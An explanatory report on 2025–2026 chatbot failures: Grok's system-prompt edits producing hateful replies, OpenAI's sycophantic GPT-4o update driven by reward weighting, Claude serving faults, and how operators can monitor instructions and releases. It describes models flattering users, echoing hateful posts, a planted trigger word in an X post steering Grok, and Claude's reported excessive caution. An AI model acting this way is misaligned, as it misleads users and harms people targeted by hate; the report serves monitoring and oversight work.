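xAI apologised late on 11 July and gave much more detail than it had in May. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company's statement, which described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". xAI's engineers had run ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour persisted, and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of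 the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together these lines made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

Ablation is the right method, but if either of two lines is enough to cause the behaviour, removing one at a time will change nothing and both will look harmless. With three suspect lines, engineers should test all eight combinations on the same set of posts, several times each, because replies vary.

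Ablations also can't show that the instructions were the whole cause. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison, objected that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. A model's weights and training affect how easily it gives way to bad instructions. A backdoor scanner would still have had nothing to find, since the model needed no hidden trigger. It would have been more useful to test the model on hostile threads with several different prompts before release.

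### What became of the three promises

In its May statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour monitoring team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did publish the prompts. This was more than some competitors did at the time, since Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed none for their leading systems. But the published text did not always match what was running. Willison searched the history of the public repository and found no trace of the line about offending the politically correct. In Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he described xAI's publishing process as manual and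 called for one that updates the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

The repository therefore could not have shown the change of 7 July in time. It did show the edits of the holiday weekend, which gave reporters a day's warning that something was changing. Because it was incomplete, it also misled people about the cause. On 10 July Willison guessed that the published lines on media bias and political incorrectness were to blame, which was reasonable, but xAI's explanation contradicted him two days later.

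It worked better in the following week. xAI found that when a user asked its new model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the web and answered with the "MechaHitler" joke. When a user asked what it thought, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions. xAI added lines to the prompt to stop both and published them by 15 July. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, the repository was still available about a year after it opened, with files for the chat assistant and the X bot. However, a file on GitHub can't prove that the same text is running on X.

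There is less evidence about whether anyone reviewed the July update. The explanation that Engadget quotes does not mention a review. The update changed code, and a reviewer who saw only the code might not have realised that it would bring back old instructions. If xAI's new checks covered only edits to the prompt file, they would not have stopped the update.

The monitoring team should have been at work by July, but the faulty update went live at night in California and xAI says it discovered the problem in the morning. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The monitoring team may have been a separate group. xAI did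 not answer when PolitiFact asked in July what it was doing about hate speech.

### How to monitor a chatbot's instructions

Integrity monitoring is easier for instructions than for weights because instructions are short and people can read them. An operator needs four measures, and the Grok incidents show where each can fail.

The first step is for the operator to put every instruction under version control, which records the author, time and reason for each change and can restore any earlier version. This has to cover all the text that software can add to the model's input. In February the offending line was in the text for search results, and in July it came from old code. Anything no longer used should be deleted, since a later update may reactivate it.

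The second measure is two-person approval, enforced by software. After a second employee approves a new version, the system signs its hash, and the servers load only instructions with a valid signature. Editing the file directly, as somebody seems to have done in May, would then have no effect on X. Emergencies need a faster route, but it can be limited to restoring an earlier approved version. Approval doesn't help if the second employee also thinks the change is a good idea, as may have happened with the edits over the July weekend.

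Next, the operator compares the running text with the approved text. For this comparison, the software should copy the full input just before it enters the model. In July, the approved file could have been untouched while the assembled input contained extra lines. A check at this last step would have reported a mismatch on the first reply after 11 p.m.

The two texts are never identical, because the approved version is a template with blanks for things like the date, the user's name and the thread. A program has to mask these parts before it compares hashes, so the comparison misses any instructions they contain. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer showed that he could post text on X that made Grok answer any question containing a certain nonsense word with a poem promoting a product. The word worked like a backdoor's trigger, although the instruction was in an ordinary post and not in the weights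 or the system prompt. The operator can log the masked parts and search them for instructions, but can't approve them in advance.

A publisher that rents its model can check for changes only in the text it sends. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without giving it any instructions. The model gave the correct date, so OpenAI was apparently adding its own text to the prompt.

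The last measure is to ask the running chatbot a fixed set of questions every hour, by the same route that users take, and compare the answers with earlier ones. This can catch faults in any layer. In May almost any questions would have revealed the fault. If half of all replies mentioned South Africa, the chance of getting normal answers to all of 20 questions about sport and television would be about one in a million. If only 1% of replies were affected, 20 questions would have an 18% chance of catching one, and about 300 would be needed for a 95% chance.

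The choice of questions also matters. Catching the February change would have required a question about misinformation on X. In July the bot echoed the posts around it, so polite questions might not have exposed the fault. The test set therefore needs some invented threads with hateful posts, where the correct reply is a refusal or a rebuttal. For some questions, the operator should supply saved search results so that the day's news can't change the answer. This kind of test is meant to detect sudden, obvious faults, and measuring a slight slant on one politician takes far more answers.

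An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year, and people would soon start to ignore them. If the software sends an alert only after two failures in a row, and the errors are independent, that falls to about one a year. Waiting for the second failure delays the alert by an hour, which is still far less than the 16 hours in July.

### What regulators and courts have decided

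As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ruled on the cause of any of the three incidents. Public information about the causes comes largely from xAI. Walls's screenshots support the company's account of the February incident, but outsiders have had no way to check the text it blamed for the May and July incidents.

The European Commission came closest to examining the changes. On 19 September 2025 it sent X a request for information about Grok that included questions on the antisemitic posts, according to the Commission's statement in IT-Online. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation covers whether X did this properly before deploying Grok's functions in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates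 Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The immediate cause was a later scandal, in which users had Grok make sexualised pictures of real women and children. But a Commission spokesman also listed antisemitic content among the reasons, as Sigmalive reports from Cyprus in *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. The Commission stressed that opening a case does not prejudge the result.

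The investigation also covers whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding functions that critically affect the platform's risks. If so, it will matter to X and other platforms whether a rewritten system prompt can count as such a change. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission had not announced an outcome when she wrote on 3 December 2026.

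The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over other matters, including its blue checkmarks. X is challenging the fine in the EU's General Court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

Police searched X's Paris office in February 2026 in an investigation that covers Holocaust denial by Grok and sexualised images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). In mid-May 2025, around the time of the "white genocide" replies, Grok had cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, but nobody has shown that the same edit caused both. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April 2026. In May, the public prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda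 Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

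## Faults in ChatGPT and Claude in 2025 that their makers' tests missed

ChatGPT and Claude each got worse for many users in 2025 without anybody tampering with them. In April, OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter users. In August and September, faults in the software that serves Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, damaged some of its answers. Both companies had tested their changes beforehand, and both later published post-mortems explaining what failed and why nobody caught it sooner. Outsiders can't check the figures in these post-mortems, although most of the figures reflect badly on the company that published them. Monitoring that misses an accident on this scale would probably also miss an attacker trying to stay hidden.

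### The update that flattered users

OpenAI gave GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time, five major updates in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the last stage of training for each update is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. In simplified form, an answer's total score is

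R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + …

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is that signal's weight.

The April update to ChatGPT added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for popularity with users, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1 and popularity a weight of 0.5, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.00 to 0.95. If the weight on popularity rises to 0.7, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.13 to 1.08, and training starts to favour flattery although the quality signal hasn't changed.

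The update changed several things, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of the user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree) in check. The new model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

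Before the release, OpenAI had evidence from offline tests, an A/B test and expert testers. The offline tests, which run the model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, a small number of users got the new model, and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users suggested that they liked it. This was weak evidence, because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the model had just been trained to get. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for.

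OpenAI released a ChatGPT update with good test results despite a few testers' subjective doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The doubts would have been hard to act on, since experienced testers probably have some complaint about every release, but nobody seems to have turned them into a test that could have shown whether they were justified.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

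OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release even if the metrics looked good, and that it would announce subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and also sells it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in late August.

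| Fault | Models | Began | Fixed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Stray characters in replies | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Most likely token missing | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among machines, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

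The stray characters came from a misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips, which sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some computer code contained obvious syntax errors.

The missing token was the hardest fault to diagnose. Before choosing the next token, the software discards very unlikely candidates, typically keeping the most likely ones whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. It used an approximate search to find these quickly, but an error in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the search return wrong results. If the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03 and the search misses the first, the software has to choose between two unlikely tokens.

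A workaround had been hiding this error in the approximate search. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the most likely token sometimes vanished at a temperature of 0. In August 2025 its engineers found what they believed was the root cause. Some calculations used 16 bits per number and others 32, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. The engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the search error. That error appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and even turning on debugging tools could affect it, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code there as a precaution.

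Users began to complain in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the change to load balancing. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing fault began, the company told users that it had identified the root causes (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025).

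### How averages hide a fault

OpenAI's flattering model reached every user but lasted less than a week. Claude's routing fault lasted a month and affected far fewer requests. If a share q of answers is affected and their success rate drops by δ, the average success rate falls by only q·δ.

Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so this example assumes a success rate of 90% on the correct servers and 70% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average falls to 89.84%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for political slant, an engineer would need about 555,000 scored answers from before the fault and as many from after it began to detect this drop reliably. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, about 1,600 from each period would be enough. Comparing the correct and wrong servers directly would take only about 60 answers from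 each.

Engineers therefore have to break the figures down by server, model, platform and user setting. OpenAI did this when its models began mentioning goblins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the release of GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming until it looked at the personality settings that users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average response under other settings.

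A reward signal that encouraged ChatGPT's Nerdy style gave higher scores to metaphors about creatures. The habit of using them then spread to conversations without that setting, partly because OpenAI reused the model's own text in later training. This habit was harmless, but one that spread the same way could easily have been political. Although nobody had planted it, it closely resembled a weak backdoor because it was strongest under one condition.

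Breaking the figures down also produces more false alarms, just as checking answers about fifty politicians for slant does, so engineers should repeat any alarming comparison on new answers.

Individual users can notice a fault that barely changes average quality. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 1% chance of this, a person who sent 36 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one. But Anthropic's routing tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. Their contradictory reports made the problem look random.

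### What a fixed test set can find

Engineers run a fixed test set on every new version of a model, but it can detect only the faults its questions expose. OpenAI's test sets did not check for flattery. Anthropic's missed the degradation in Claude's replies partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that grades only the final answer could give full credit to a reply that contained errors along the way.

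A test on a separate machine bypasses the routing software, so it can't find a routing fault. Anthropic now says it will run its quality tests continuously on the live service, and it has added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code and related products. One, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence, but users objected, and the company restored the old default on 7 April. Another, on 26 March, was an efficiency change that should have cleared old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Instead it cleared the reasoning at every turn from then on, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several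 kinds of test missed the error, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

The last change added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no sign of harm, and released it on 16 April. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. Drops of this size are easy to miss because detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 answers from each version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

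None of these changes affected the API, so the hourly tests that outsiders run on model endpoints would not have detected them. Users had been complaining for weeks, and many did not trust the eventual explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that some felt "gaslit", and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

### Staged release and rollback

In a canary release, a provider sends a small share of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. Engineers compare the two groups over the same hours, so that the day's news or a surge in traffic affects both. If the new version does no worse, the provider increases its share in steps, for example from 1% to 10% to 100%.

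The time spent at each step, called the soak period, determines how rare a fault the provider can find. For example, if a service gives a million answers a day and 1% of them come from the new version, that version gives 10,000 answers a day. A fault that puts foreign characters in 1 answer in 10,000 then has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance of appearing within three days. A program can search for such characters automatically, so one case may be enough to alert the provider.

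Anthropic already used canary groups in 2025, and OpenAI's A/B test was similar. Comparing a canary group with other users helps only if the provider measures something that the fault makes worse, and flattery improved the ratings OpenAI was watching. The fault also has to appear during the soak period, but a different change made Claude's routing fault worse more than three weeks after it began. A planted backdoor would also go undetected if nobody in the canary group typed its trigger.

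After the full release, a provider can sample live answers and have a person or another model score them. This covers questions the test's designers didn't think of, but privacy protections limit it. Anthropic restricts when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, and says this made the 2025 faults harder to investigate. Automatic counts, such as the share of English questions that get replies in another script, need much less access to what people wrote.

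A rollback to the previous version can start before anyone understands the fault, as it did with Sonnet 4. The provider has to keep the old weights, instructions and serving software together and be able to switch back quickly. OpenAI spent about a day on its rollback to avoid causing new problems, and the edited system prompt reduced the damage in the meantime. A rollback is harder when the fault has already entered a newer model's training. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had traced the goblins to their source, so the company had to add an instruction discouraging them.

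### What providers tell users

OpenAI tells users about changes mainly through its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). An update of 29 October 2026 shows how far the company has kept its promise to disclose limitations. The new version of GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free service, gives shorter and less flattering answers. In an addendum published the same day, OpenAI reported that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model. Infobae notes that the error rates appear only in a chart, without figures in the text. A publisher whose readers use the free service could learn that accuracy had slipped, but not by how much. On a test of mental health conversations, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The standard error for the new version was about 0.97, and if the old version's was similar, the fall is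 slightly larger than chance would normally produce.

When users get no explanation for a model's behaviour, they tend to supply their own. In November 2026 several people accused Claude of sabotaging their AI research. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* quotes Edwin Arbus of Anthropic, who denied this and attributed some cases to excessive caution. He acknowledged an error during the first two days of the model Fable 5, and said that Anthropic had deliberately limited some research abilities in Fable 5.2. Asking Claude doesn't settle which explanation is right, just as asking Grok didn't in May 2025. The entrepreneur Drew Breunig pointed out that Claude almost always apologises after a failed session, even if it made the right decision.

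The EU's AI Act has rules relevant to such faults, but they mainly apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. Article 15 requires these systems to be robust, with measures where appropriate against poisoned training data and pre-trained components. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. A general chatbot or a news summariser isn't usually high-risk, although a system intended to influence how people vote would be.

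These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Providers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation, which should help a publisher that rents one. They must also protect their most capable models against security threats and report serious incidents involving them to the European Commission's AI Office. For models already on the market by 2 August 2025, including GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, providers have until August 2027 to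 comply.

The Act counts an incident as serious if, for example, it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. Stray Thai words would not qualify, but the flattering update might have if someone had stopped a medicine with ChatGPT's encouragement and come to serious harm. The Act does not generally require chatbot providers to tell ordinary users when a model changes or gets worse.

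Ordinary users have had a right to know that they are talking to a machine since 2 August 2026, when other rules on labelling generated content also began to apply, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The amendments also give the AI Office more power over systems built on general-purpose models and those inside very large platforms, according to 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. This power appears to cover both ChatGPT and Grok on X.

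Another amendment could make monitoring easier. Providers of any AI system may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, if strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. A provider could use this data to check whether a chatbot treats some groups of users worse than others, a difference that an average over all users would hide.
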